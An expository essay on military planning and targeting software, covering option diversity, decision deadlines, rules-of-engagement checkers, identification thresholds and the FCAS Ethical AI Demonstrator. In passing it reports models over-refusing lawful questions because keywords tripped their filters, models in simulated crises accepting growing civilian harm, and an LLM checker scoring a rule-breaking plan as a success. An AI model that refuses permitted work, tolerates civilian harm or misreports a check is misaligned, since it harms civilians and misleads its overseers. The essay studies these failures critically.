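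Uncertainty about outcomes reduces the capacity of the channel between a commander's orders and their results. Suppose the commander can order an attack on a bridge or a depot, but interference garbles one order in ten and the jets attack the other target. The capacity falls from one bit to 0.53 bits, although the screen still shows two plans.

Empowerment also has faults. It depends on how finely one distinguishes outcomes. If the danger to the pilots counts, the high and low routes lead to different outcomes, and the figure for the three plans rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. Empowerment also counts good and terrible outcomes equally, so adding a plan to crash the jets into a hillside would increase the commander's empowerment. And when one treats results as certain, a second route to the same target adds nothing. But if each route independently has an 80 percent chance of being passable,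 having both raises the chance of reaching the bridge from 80 to 96 percent.

A measure of diversity does not need a sharp line between "same" and "different". Schubert and colleagues calculate the distance between two arrangements as

distance = 1 − (1 − m/n) × (1 − d)

where n is the number of platoons, m is how many of them the two arrangements place differently, and d is the gap between the two scores as a share of the full range. With seven platoons and scores a tenth of the range apart, arrangements that differ in one placement have a distance of 0.23. If they differ in five, the distance is 0.74.

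The software groups similar arrangements and can show the best of each group. For seven platoons, it found 51 groups, but only two contained an arrangement that stopped the enemy. The best group had 14 members, which would count as 14 options if each arrangement were counted separately. The simulated enemy always keeps to the same routes, so plans from many different groups could fail together if the real enemy turned off earlier. A measure of diversity should therefore also compare the assumptions behind the plans.

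A commander needs alternatives to the top-ranked plan because the weights used in the ranking may be wrong, the model may have left something out, or conditions may change. Some economists value a set of options only by its best member, and by that standard showing only the top-ranked plan loses nothing if the ranking is right.

### Latest decision times

None of these measures shows how long the options will last. For a plan with a deadline, the latest decision time is

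latest decision time = deadline − time to carry out the plan − time to prepare it

The jets need 20 minutes to reach the bridge by the low route, and passing on the orders takes five. They have to arrive by 10:40, so the commander must decide by 10:15. The high route also takes 20 minutes, but the jamming aircraft needs 12 minutes to get into position, so the commander must choose that plan by 10:08. The attack on the depot has no deadline, but the jets only have enough fuel to circle until 10:25, so the commander has until 10:20 to order it.

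If the staff deliberate for ten minutes, they lose the high route. Two plans with different outcomes remain, so the commander still has one bit of choice but no second route to the bridge. After 16 minutes, only the depot is left, and after 21, the jets have to go home. Nobody has rejected a plan, and a log of decisions would show nothing unusual.

Software can add to the delay. If planning took the 456 seconds that Schubert and colleagues measured, a run started at 10:00 would end 24 seconds before the high route lapsed. They suggest showing the best plan found so far while the search continues. This saves time, but the commander becomes familiar with early plans before better ones appear.

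Latest decision times also help a commander decide whether to gather more information. If the drone can check the valley again in six minutes, the commander will have the result at 10:06 and can still choose any of the three plans. A ten-minute check may still be worthwhile, but the commander should know before ordering it that the high route will no longer be available when the result arrives.

These times are estimates. Suppose the flight by the low route takes 20 minutes on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of two minutes. If the screen shows "10:15" and the commander waits until then to decide, the jets have only an even chance of arriving by 10:40. To be 95 percent sure of arriving in time, the commander has to decide about 3.3 minutes earlier, shortly before 10:12.

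### Designing for choice

Plans are real alternatives only if they differ in ways that matter to the commander, so Schubert and colleagues would show one plan from each group. For the jets, the software would first show one way of attacking the bridge and one way of attacking the depot, and list the second route under the first. It should show these two plans side by side. *Choosing one at a time?* (Basu and Savani, 2017) reports that people make better decisions when they see options together than one after another.

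Excluded plans should remain accessible, along with the reason each was excluded. "300 kilograms short of fuel" is more useful than "too little fuel", because an officer who sees the number may know of a tanker nearby. If a plan breaks the rules of engagement, the screen should show which rule, so that someone can notice if the software has misread it. A short list of excluded plans would also show when one mistaken assumption, such as an outdated fuel figure, has removed several options at once.

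Staff also need to be able to add plans the software did not think of. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by US Army researchers, describes a future planning suite that would let staff change a plan by speaking, sketching on a board, moving units in a virtual sandbox, or marking parts of it as "good", "bad" or "fix that". Staff could also change the weights given to different objectives. The software would immediately adjust the plan and report its risks and benefits. This would reduce the harm from options the software never generated, but only if it can evaluate them. A planning tool that represents only 14 areas cannot score a platoon held back at the starting point. It should report that it cannot score this option rather than move the platoon into the nearest area.

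Some steps keep several plans open. Suppose the first eight minutes of the low route also lead towards the depot. If at 10:15 the commander orders the jets to set off, they leave at 10:20 and reach the fork between the two routes at 10:28. With a minute allowed for relaying the final order, the commander can choose between bridge and depot until 10:27, 12 minutes later than before. US Army planners call a prepared alternative of this kind a "branch". The flight to the fork burns fuel and may reveal the jets to enemy radar. The software should look for such shared first steps and show their drawbacks.

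Finally, the system should warn the commander before an option lapses and before an approval rules out other options. If studying a plan takes four minutes, a warning one minute before it lapses comes too late. The warning should also distinguish between losing one way to achieve an outcome and losing the outcome itself. At 10:08 the commander loses one way to attack the bridge, and at 10:15 the commander loses the last remaining way. Without this distinction, a screen full of countdowns could push the commander into choosing early.

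A requirement could read: "While at least two feasible plans with different outcomes exist, the system shall show at least two of them and the latest decision time of each." A supplier could meet this with a system that shows one serious plan and one absurd one. The commander should therefore set minimum standards beforehand, such as a limit on expected losses, and only plans that meet them should count. If only one plan meets them, the system should report this instead of inventing a second.

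### Experiments on option awareness

Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and at several universities have tested whether people choose better when a display compares their options. *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, by Drury, Klein and colleagues, distinguishes situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next, from "option awareness", which means understanding how good the available options are compared with each other. The researchers worked on emergency services, where a dispatcher may know everything about a fire and still send too few trucks.

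The software simulates each option many times, varying factors the dispatcher cannot control, such as the size of an explosion or the traffic. For each run, it adds up the cost of sending the trucks, the damage, the casualties, and the risk of having too few trucks for the next emergency. The display shows the spread of costs for each number of trucks, from zero to five, as a box plot. In one example, sending one truck had the lowest cost in the typical, best and worst cases.

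The aim is to find robust options, which give acceptable results under the widest range of conditions. An option that is optimal under the most likely conditions may do badly if those conditions change. Drury and colleagues distinguish three levels of option awareness: seeing which option is most robust, understanding which conditions make it succeed or fail, and using that knowledge to improve it. In their simulations of small fires, sending more than three trucks from Station B always gave a good result if they arrived in under seven minutes. A dispatcher who knows this will check the traffic before choosing a station.

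To test such displays, the researchers needed cases that were difficult for known reasons. *A principled method of scenario design for testing emergency response decision-making* (Drury, More and colleagues, 2009) describes how they built these cases by combining conflicting features, such as a small fire in a densely populated area. Participants decided faster when the features did not conflict, which suggests that the conflicts made the other cases harder.

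Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) reports one of four studies by Pfaff, Klein, Drury and colleagues. Participants had to send the correct number of police or fire vehicles to 40 simulated emergencies. One group saw only a description of each emergency, while the other also saw how each number of vehicles would affect the likely outcomes. The group with this option display chose correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the other group, which tended to send too few vehicles. The group with the display was also much more confident, but despite the headline, the two groups were about equally fast.

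A gain of 25 percentage points is large, and the display did not slow decisions. But participants with the display were still wrong a third of the time, and greater confidence makes those mistakes more dangerous. The task was also much simpler than planning an air strike, because the options differed only in the number of vehicles. The correct answers probably came from the same kind of cost model as the display. If so, the study shows that people can use a good model's results, but it does not show whether they notice when the model is wrong.

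The team later gave its displays to working emergency responders in a week-long simulation. *Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013) describes one display that helped responders borrow vehicles from neighbouring towns. In one example, four ways of borrowing 11 fire trucks had the same arrival times but left the lenders with very different gaps in their own cover. A list ranked by arrival time would not have shown this difference. Similarly, two plans may destroy the bridge at the same minute while only one leaves another unit without air cover.

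Drury and colleagues also cite research in which doctors interpreted diagnostic tests correctly more than four times as often when they saw counts of cases instead of probabilities. A planning screen could therefore show that the jets reached the bridge in 80 of 100 simulated flights, and what happened in the other 20.

### AI as an option generator

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that AI should produce options for people and never decide between them. They cite a small 1992 flight-simulator study in which an electronic checklist recommended shutting down one engine, although the ordinary instruments indicated that the other was more badly damaged. Three quarters of crews with the electronic checklist shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of crews with a paper one. Crews with the electronic checklist also tended to discuss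 less information before acting.

French and Lindsay conclude from such cases that a system must never offer only one course of action, because a single option takes on the authority of an order. They also worry that people who stop making decisions lose the skill, and that nobody will be responsible when a decision goes wrong. A system that offers several options, with their advantages and drawbacks, would keep people practising and leave them responsible. It could also help under stress, when people tend to focus on one part of a problem or believe they have only two choices. An officer who sees only "attack the trucks" or "lose the jets" might benefit from a reminder that the depot is within reach.

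Generating options is becoming easier. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes large language models as a potential way to produce military plans quickly. One such system, COA-GPT, takes a mission description as text or images and returns plans within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). This speed gives people more time to compare plans, or far more of them to consider.

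Critics can reply that a list of options also steers people. Another flight-simulator study that French and Lindsay cite supports this. Participants with an automated aid noticed only 59 percent of the problems it failed to announce, while participants without one noticed 97 percent. People who rely on software to find their options may similarly overlook the ones it omits. McDowell and colleagues illustrate the danger, apparently unintentionally, in a fictional scene about a future battle. The software offers a major three plans ranked by expected success, but the major studies only the top two, so a longer list would not have led the major to consider the third.

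Staff could reduce this anchoring by sketching their own plan before they see the software's. The software would then criticise and extend their plan. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think but for Myself*, compared an assistant of this kind, which builds on the user's own reasoning, with one that gives recommendations. Their participants made investment decisions, so the comparison is weak evidence about officers under fire. Staff with hours to plan can easily write a first draft, but there may be no time for one when the first option lapses in eight minutes.

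More options can also slow a decision. If studying a plan takes four minutes, three plans take 12, and the high route lapses before the staff have finished. Eight plans would take 32 minutes, by which time even the depot is out of reach. Drury and colleagues note that people who face too many options may take the one that is easiest to carry out. The number of plans on the first screen should therefore depend on the time available. If the first plan lapses in eight minutes, the commander has time to study two, and these should be one for the bridge and one for the depot.

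Keeping options open can cause a mission to fail. A commander who waits for better information may lose a bridge, and one who keeps a reserve has fewer forces for the main attack. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, it took seven platoons to stop the enemy. A commander with seven platoons who held one back would lose, while a commander with ten could hold back three. Software that always recommended keeping a reserve, or always recommended committing every platoon, would give one of them bad advice. Before deciding, both commanders need to see that stopping the enemy takes seven platoons.

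## Software that checks options against law and engagement rules

The rules of engagement prohibited two of the commander's eight plans: attacking all four trucks without further checks, and flying through a neutral country's airspace. Koch calls software that checks for such violations "normative" assistance. Koch treats legal and ethical limits as another kind of context information that a system can combine with sensor data, but for simplicity deals only with rules of engagement. In the 2022 design, the operator can ask whether an attack on a marked object would comply, and then confirms the result.

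### From written orders to a warning

Orders first have to be converted into a format that software can apply. Lincoln's *The compile-and-execute path for command intent* (2026) describes a US Army hackathon prototype that does this. Lincoln's *ROE → MissionArtifact* explains that a language model reads the numbered paragraphs of the orders and fills in a form with zones, identification criteria, prohibitions and the rank that may approve each kind of attack. A simple program rejects any entry that the checking software cannot handle. A staff officer then compares the form with the original text, paragraph by paragraph, and corrects it. Finally, the commander signs it digitally.

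Lincoln's *MissionArtifact → decision* follows a proposal in a scripted demonstration to fire a 30-millimetre gun at a radar contact. In the script, the contact is probably a friendly drone returning home. The software, which uses no language model for the check itself, blocks the shot on three grounds. The contact is inside the no-fire area around a friendly base, it has neither of the two required confirmations, and its position is 81 seconds old, past the 30-second limit. For the first two grounds, the log lists the relevant paragraph of the commander's orders.

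Proposals that break no rule get a score from 0 to 1, which combines confidence, impact, reversibility and trust in the sources. The software lets an action go ahead automatically if it scores below 0.20 and blocks it if it scores 0.80 or higher. The gun shot scored 0.78, so without the separate prohibitions the software would have referred it to a higher level instead of blocking it, even though the software rated confidence in the identification at zero. Absolute prohibitions therefore have to stay outside any weighted score.

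The grounds also need careful wording, because an investigator could easily confuse two uses of "satisfied". In the log, the word marks rules that did not block the shot, while in the documentation it is also used for a prohibition that does block a shot.

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, also use language models during the mission. Their software retrieves the three rules worded most like a command, and a model drafts a plan from them. The same model, with different instructions, then checks the plan. The researchers tested four small models on ten commands in a simulated checkpoint. One command, to send everything to the east gate, conflicted with a rule that each gate must keep at least one drone, vehicle or robot. Some models produced plans that followed the command and left other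 gates unguarded, and the second check could still count this as a success. One of the four models passed all ten tests, but ten commands are too few to rely on. The software could also fail to retrieve a relevant rule that is worded differently from the command.

The last step is to tell soldiers when they choose something contrary to the law or the rules of engagement. Koch writes in the 2024 essay that they "must be informed of this in an appropriate manner".

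### What software can and cannot judge

Koch draws on comments by the German lawyer Tassilo Singer to explain the limits of this software, starting with whether engineers can translate a legal principle into an algorithm. A no-fly zone is easy to translate because the software only has to compare a position with a boundary. Koch expects that engineers can also translate many of the rules for carrying out a mission. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants is harder because the software needs a threshold for how certain the classification must be.

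Koch believes that proportionality cannot be translated into software. It forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the situation. An SA-22 that threatens eight aircraft in the next ten minutes may justify a risk to civilians that the same launcher would not justify if it had no rockets.

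*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, illustrates the difference between knowing this rule and applying it. It gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models, most of them now outdated, averaged about 95 percent. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 casualties are excessive, as the commander must.

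An armoured vehicle remains a military target when it parks near a school, and whether the law permits an attack depends on how much harm the attack would do to civilians. Designers may be tempted to replace this judgement with a simpler rule. In the town scenario by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, and the operator asks whether it is now an eligible target. The assistant answers that it is not, because of the school. Engineers could encode this rule in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about vehicles, groups of people and protected buildings. Commanders may issue rules stricter than the law, often with good reason, but this rule would forbid an attack even when the school is empty and permit one beside a crowded market that is missing from the map.

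In the same scenario, software also adds a lawful option by predicting where a hostile convoy will be far enough from civilians and protected buildings. The operator approves the attack once the convoy gets there.

Another shortcut is to check options against a numerical limit on civilian harm. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapts the "non-combatant casualty value" from military doctrine to measure how much civilian harm language models tolerate. In 90 simulated crises, all three models, which are now outdated, sometimes chose civilian targets, and the average value of their choices rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. This is a reason for people to set any such limit themselves. A rule that a general must approve every attack with more than five expected civilian deaths is easy to encode, but an attack expected to kill four could still be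 disproportionate. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain*, Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that civilian protection will decline if states "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment".

Software can still supply facts for the judgement. The US Department of Defense reports that its centre for civilian protection developed a "civilian environment layer" for the targeting software Maven and an assistant that cut the time to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, reply that nobody has independently verified this and that saving time does not make the information more accurate. They add that the centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025, which may leave too few people to keep the information current.

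In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Koch and Keisinger want "synthetic legal advisors" to start with the simple rules and leave the complex ones to people. The software could take over more as operators come to understand and trust it. That may work for complicated rules about zones and permissions, but not for proportionality, which requires a judgement that cannot be reduced to calculation, however much operators trust the software.

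### Tests, audits and tamper protection

Koch argues that technical design can make a system comply with a principle if engineers can translate that principle into numerical criteria. The system must stay within its limits with a probability "bordering on certainty". To show this, engineers would test the software in an isolated environment with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system, and then in real trials. Independent auditors would examine it, and operators would train with it. If anyone tampered with the controls, a protective system would block all automatic attacks until someone unlocked them with a special key.

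Koch also points out that the individual solutions have to work together. One rule may keep a drone out of a zone, while another sends it home by the shortest route when it loses contact. If the zone lies on that route, the drone cannot obey both rules, and testing each rule separately would not reveal the conflict.

Audits have practical limits too. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) notes that companies' proprietary algorithms restrict government scrutiny, and that frequent updates make it hard to keep records current. In April 2026, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy software during a single flight. An audit of one company's software would not cover the other two. These problems are a reason to use a separate monitor, which keeps whatever software is running within tested limits and can hand control back to a person.

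*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) adds protection against tampering with the check itself. Each designated officer would have a separately administered check, and the system could use force only if every check allowed it, so a single compromised component could not authorise an attack. But wrong refusals add up. If three independent checks each refuse 2 percent of lawful attacks, together they block about 6 percent. The software is also meant to apply the commander's judgement to each engagement "at the speed of the system", but at that speed it can apply only limits that the commander set beforehand.

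### What a threshold commits a force to

Koch takes the military reporting scale as evidence that armed forces already use numerical thresholds. The scale uses "possibly" for chances below 30 percent, "likely" for 30 to 90 percent, and "probable" for anything higher. But armed forces use it to describe reports, and it would make a poor rule for attacks. If a force could attack everyone who was "likely" to be a combatant, it could attack people with a 31 percent chance of being one, and about 69 of every 100 such attacks would hit civilians. At 89 percent, which also counts as "likely", about 11 would. The words are also easy to confuse, because "likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same in everyday English.

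Koch warns that a threshold may imply accepting two civilian victims in 100 attacks. That figure corresponds to a threshold of 98 percent if every target is exactly at the limit. Most targets would be above the limit, so the average number of victims would be lower, but the force would have accepted the two-in-100 risk for each target at the limit. A system could comply with the threshold almost without fail and still attack those civilians.

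The choice of threshold also contains a moral weighting. Suppose h is the harm of attacking a civilian and b is the benefit of attacking a combatant. If these were the only considerations, an attack would be worthwhile when the probability p that the target is a combatant satisfies

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (h + b).

A threshold of 98 percent means that the harm of attacking a civilian (h) counts 49 times as much as the benefit of attacking a combatant (b). At 90 percent it counts nine times as much, and at 30 percent less than half as much. An engineer who sets a threshold therefore makes the kind of value judgement that Koch considers impossible to automate.

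People misidentify targets too, and a published threshold at least makes the accepted error visible, which is a good argument for having one. Shoker and Dorsey object that turning judgements that depend on context into numerical thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choices. A force can take account of both points by using the threshold only to rule attacks out, so that nobody attacks on a software identification that scores below it and a person still has to decide whether to attack when one scores above it.

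### Why a high score need not mean a high probability

Even a carefully chosen threshold is useless if the number on the screen is not the probability that the target is hostile. Suppose 1,000 vehicles drive through the valley, of which 20 are hostile. A classifier catches 95 percent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It flags 19 of the 20 hostile vehicles and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, or 68 in all. The probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile is

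19 / (19 + 49) = 0.28.

The classifier flags 95 percent of hostile vehicles. The commander needs to know what share of flagged vehicles are hostile, which also depends on how rare hostile vehicles are. With 49 harmless vehicles for every hostile one, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

The score on the screen may differ from the probability that the label is correct. A neural network usually divides 100 percent among the labels it knows, so a grain truck can score 95 percent as an SA-22 because it looks even less like the other options. Calibration can correct this, but only in places where the share of hostile vehicles is similar to that in the calibration data.

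A flagged vehicle in this valley is only "possibly" hostile on the reporting scale, but a displayed score of 95 percent would make it "probable". If all 68 flagged vehicles had that score, a rule that allowed attacks on "probable" targets would expose the 49 harmless ones to attack. For 90 percent of the flagged vehicles to be hostile, the classifier could wrongly flag only two of the 980 harmless vehicles, an error rate of 0.2 percent instead of 5 percent.

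Requiring a second confirmation is more realistic. If another sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 18 of the 19 hostile vehicles and two or three of the 49 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile then rises from 28 to 88 percent. But if both sensors misclassify the same tarpaulin as a launcher, the second adds little information.

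The Lincoln prototype requires two confirmations, with minimum confidence levels between 70 and 80 percent depending on the source. Suppose two independent sources report 80 and 75 percent, and testers calibrated both on recordings in which half the contacts were hostile. The likelihood ratios are then 4 and 3. Where only one contact in 50 is hostile, the odds that this contact is hostile are 12 to 49, a probability of about 20 percent, yet it passes the check. An encoded threshold should therefore apply to the probability after the software has adjusted it for the local share of hostile contacts, and the screen should show the share it assumed.

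### Blocking, warning and asking for a reason

A filter that hides unlawful plans protects civilians even when the commander is tired or careless, but it can also hide lawful plans by mistake. If it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly hiding each lawful plan, independently of the others, the commander has a 14 percent chance of losing at least one of the three feasible plans.

Language models can make similar mistakes. Johns and colleagues found that some models refused to answer questions about lawful conduct, apparently because terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent" triggered their safety filters. These refusals were rare, but they tended to concern important matters such as when troops may open fire.

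A correctly encoded rule can also block a lawful action if it leaves out an exception. The Lincoln prototype blocks any shot at a contact in the no-fire area around the friendly base. That would include a shot at an enemy drone diving at the base, even though rules of engagement normally allow troops to defend themselves. The log has a field for a human override, but the crew would need to make that override within seconds.

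Warnings keep the option open, but people may ignore them. The base-rate problem also applies here. If 20 of 1,000 orders break a rule and the checker has the same error rates as the classifier, only 28 percent of its warnings are correct. Officers would learn to dismiss them, as people do with other frequent alerts.

Requiring a stated reason makes people stop and think, and leaves a better record than a click. But nobody has time to type one when an SA-22 is about to launch, although a spoken reason might be possible in slower cases. People may also learn to enter the same phrase every time, so someone has to read the reasons afterwards. No published trial seems to compare blocking, warnings and stated reasons in military use.

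Koch wants operators to be able to say "nevertheless" and override the software, but also demands that soldiers obey international law and the rules of engagement "at any rate". These demands are compatible if an override can correct the software but doesn't excuse a breach of the law. Overriding the software to hold fire should take one click, while overriding it to attack should require a reason and, where time allows, a second person.

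*Policy Cards* (2025) supports such differences between rules. Its example for a drone mission-planning assistant prohibits autonomous attacks, refers target designations to a higher level, and keeps a permanent record of overrides. For the commander of the jets, a similar scheme could look like this:

| Case | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule and reliable data | A route crosses neutral airspace. | Block the plan, but list it with the rule and the map that the software used. |
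| Exact rule with exceptions | An enemy drone attacks from inside a no-fire area. | Block automatic fire, but let a named officer override the block and record the reason. |
| Uncertain identification | Only one sensor has flagged a truck. | Block automatic attack, warn the operator, and show which confirmation is missing. |
| Value judgement | Civilians live next to the truck. | Give no verdict. Show the expected harm with its uncertainty, and ask for the commander's reasons. |

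## The Ethical AI Demonstrator

Koch's 2022 design put rule checks of this kind on the same screen as the video and the evidence. Work on the simulator had begun a year earlier. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, Airbus, the main German contractor for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), hired FKIE and the firm Data Machine Intelligence Solutions to develop the simulator with the help of former fighter pilots. The stated goal was to lay the foundations for certifying FCAS and approving it on ethical grounds.

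Airbus therefore commissioned the simulator, supplied the recognition software inside it, and stood to gain from the approval. That is a reasonable way to build a prototype, but an authority would want someone else to run the tests before relying on the results.

### The scenario and the 2023 version

The FCAS Forum's slides from October 2021 set the flight near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis, where the main force has to destroy an enemy power relay station. Two batteries of SA-22s already protect the station, and two more move in from the north and south. Two military convoys also cross the area, one of them as a distraction from the battery arriving from the north. Only the first battery stays in place throughout. An operator who has identified a truck may have to find it again ten minutes later, and a new launcher may arrive while the operator is busy with a convoy.

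Osswald and colleagues describe the version of the demonstrator that existed by 2023. Its synthetic 4K video comes from the environment that Airbus uses to train pilots, where a scripted aircraft with a camera pod films vehicles that follow a preset scenario. Synthetic video is well suited to testing because the designers know what each vehicle is and can mark each of the recognition model's answers right or wrong. But the model's error rate on this video may differ greatly from its error rate with a real camera in fog.

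The recognition model, CeMoreDeep, also belongs to Airbus and has two parts. A convolutional neural network turns the image into a list of numerical features, and a support vector machine uses those features to detect and label objects. The support vector machine's raw output is a distance from a learned boundary between classes, not a probability. To show a percentage on the screen, engineers have to convert that distance and then check whether the result is calibrated.

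Another Airbus program, AI Engine RT, stabilises the tracks and converts each position into latitude and longitude for a map. Without stabilisation, a box might flicker or jump from one truck to its neighbour. If the program keeps displaying a box while a truck is behind a barn, the box marks a predicted position, and the operator should be able to tell it from an observed one.

The user logs in to a web page and plays the video. The page loads the detections and heatmaps from a server, guides the user through the scenario and records the user's reactions.

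### How LIME makes a heatmap

Airbus supplied the recognition model as a black box, so FKIE needed a method that works without access to the model's interior. It chose LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. For an image, LIME usually works as follows:

1. The software divides the image into patches of similar colour and texture.
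2. It makes many copies of the image and hides a random selection of patches in each, for example by painting them grey.
3. The recognition model scores every copy for the label in question, here "SA-22".
4. The software fits a simple formula to the scores, in which copies that closely resemble the original count for more.
5. It colours each patch according to its weight in the formula.

The formula is

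score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and w₁ is that patch's weight.

Suppose only two patches of an image matter, the truck's radar and its cannon. The model's score is 0.83 when both are visible, 0.20 when only one is, and 0.05 when neither is. If all four copies count equally, the best fit is −0.07 + 0.39z₁ + 0.39z₂, and the heatmap colours both patches equally strongly. This shows the user that both parts matter, but not that the model relies on the two appearing together. The formula doesn't capture this either, since it predicts 0.32 for a truck with one visible part when the model's score is 0.20.

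The model may also score the copies oddly, because a truck with half its body painted grey looks unlike anything in the training data. The software hides patches at random, so two runs on the same image can produce somewhat different heatmaps. At 20 milliseconds per copy, a heatmap made from 1,000 copies takes 20 seconds, far longer than a ready SA-22 needs to launch. The description suggests that FKIE computed the demonstrator's heatmaps beforehand, which would avoid the wait, but a real drone would need more processors or a faster method.

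None of the five steps checks the label against the vehicle itself. If the model mistakes the unloading pipe of a grain truck for a cannon, the heatmap will highlight the pipe, just as it would highlight the cannon on a real SA-22. The heatmap correctly shows which part of the image raised the score, but the label is still wrong. Conversely, if most launchers in the training images stood on muddy ground, the model may recognise a real SA-22 by the mud, and the heatmap will look absurd even though the label is right.

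Osswald and colleagues write that LIME lets users "evaluate the quality of its classifications". It does this in the mud example, where it gives the operator a good reason to distrust the label. It helps much less in the pipe example, because a bright spot exactly where a cannon should be looks reassuring. The operator still has to recognise the object in the picture, as with the whaler's harpoon.

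### What became of the 2022 design

Koch's design included considerably more than the version FKIE and its partners described a year later. The table also shows which part of the requirement each feature would test.

| Feature in the 2022 design | Version described in 2023 | Part of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The user searches for vehicles with and without AI, for comparison. | Only use with AI | Information and decision authority |
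| The user controls several sensors on the drone. | A recorded video from one camera | Information and options |
| A magnified image shows which parts the software recognised. | A LIME heatmap beside the video | Information |
| The screen shows which sensor was decisive and how confident each type of sensor is. | No mention | Information |
| The software checks an attack against the rules of engagement. | No mention | Options |
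| The user confirms targets after weighing the evidence. | Buttons to confirm, reject or refer a detection | Decision authority |

The 2021 mock-up had fields for the rules of engagement and for signals intelligence beside each truck, but the 2023 paper mentions neither these fields nor the time limit. The software may still include all three, as a short conference paper can leave out details. If it doesn't, the user has an easier task than the designers had planned, but less evidence to work with.

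The built version exercises the information requirement best. The user sees the image, the label and some of the reasons for it, and can compare them, but they cannot question the age or origin of a report because everything comes from one video.

The demonstrator tests decision authority only in form. The reject button works, but the user doesn't face the pressures that make refusal difficult in practice, which are a superior who overrules the decision, a jet that depends on the answer, and blame afterwards for sparing a launcher. The demonstrator does not test execution, because the simulation stops before anyone fires a weapon that the user might want to call back.

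The demonstrator does worst at preserving the user's options. Empowerment, the measure used in the earlier example with eight plans, counts only what a person's actions change. The recording apparently continues in the same way whichever buttons the user presses, and it doesn't show an object again from another angle when the user refers it for investigation. The user's empowerment over the flight is therefore zero, even though three buttons for each of four trucks allow 81 combinations of answers (6.3 bits).

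The scenario is well suited to such a test. While two of the four batteries are still on the road, the main force could attack at once and face fewer launchers, or wait for better identifications and face all four. A future version could let the user choose between these plans, show the latest time at which each can be chosen, and move the enemy accordingly. It would have to run as a live simulation, which is more expensive than playing a video, but Airbus already has the scriptable environment that produced the footage.

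### Users and discussions

Osswald and colleagues report no results from users. They do not state how many people tried the demonstrator, how often they confirmed a wrong detection, or whether the heatmaps changed anyone's answer. FKIE and Airbus do not appear to have published a user study since. The recorded reactions might answer some of these questions, but only a controlled trial could separate the effect of the heatmap from that of everything else on the screen. So far, the demonstrator is evidence that engineers can build such a screen, but it is unknown whether the screen keeps people in command.

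Its makers would probably reply that they built it to start discussions, as the 2023 paper says. It did start some. According to the slides by Koch and Grohs, the working group on responsible technology decided in April 2021 to have it built, discussed version 1.0 in October 2022, and discussed version 2.0 with politicians in March 2023.

The FCAS Forum's minutes of the March meeting list the questions that came up, such as whether the AI should deliver a legally compliant result, and whether it has to understand a rule or only behave in a way that complies. One participant argued that politics and ethics should settle which decisions an AI may make at all. These are good questions, but a group could have raised them without a simulator. A simulator can add a case in which an officer confirms a grain truck and then has to explain why.

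The minutes also cite the Patriot air defence system as an example of high automation that raised no significant questions in 30 years. This is too generous, because Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three aircrew.

Koch and Grohs also presented a proposed extension, the Aerial Combat Cloud User Experience Demonstrator. It would have become part of the FCAS prototyping laboratory, where the German air force could comment on it. The combat cloud is the network through which aircraft, drones and other platforms share data, so the extension could have added the multiple data sources that the 2023 version lacks.

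### The end of the joint fighter

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017 to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter, and Spain joined them later. The programme centred on a new crewed fighter that would fly with drones called remote carriers and exchange data with them through the combat cloud. Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (AFP, 8 June 2026) reports that the French and German governments gave up the joint fighter because Dassault Aviation and Airbus could not agree on how to build it. A German official said that the "actual core" of FCAS would continue as a European system, and compared it to a nervous system connecting aircraft and drones.

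Janes lists six remaining areas of joint work: remote carriers, the combat cloud, engines, simulation, sensors and stealth. But according to Airbus' *A system of systems with the NGWS at its core*, the current FCAS contracts run only until the end of 2026. Airbus still leads work on the cloud and has joined seven other companies in a German team for a new fighter.

At a summit on 17 July 2026, the French and German governments agreed to define a "European collaborative combat standard" so that fighters and drones from different countries can work together. *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (Bundesregierung, 2026) sets no budget or date for the standard and does not mention FCAS or the combat cloud by name. Loeve and Mackenzie (2026) quote President Macron as saying that the remaining projects, including the cloud, were "continuing to progress".

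The standard may matter more to operators than the fighter. It is meant to cover shared interfaces and information sharing, which determine what a German operator can find out about a detection made by a French drone. The standard would have to include provenance records from the start so that operators can spot double counting. Under the summit text, information sharing should be "sovereign, interoperable and scalable", but the text does not specify what operators must be able to see or refuse.

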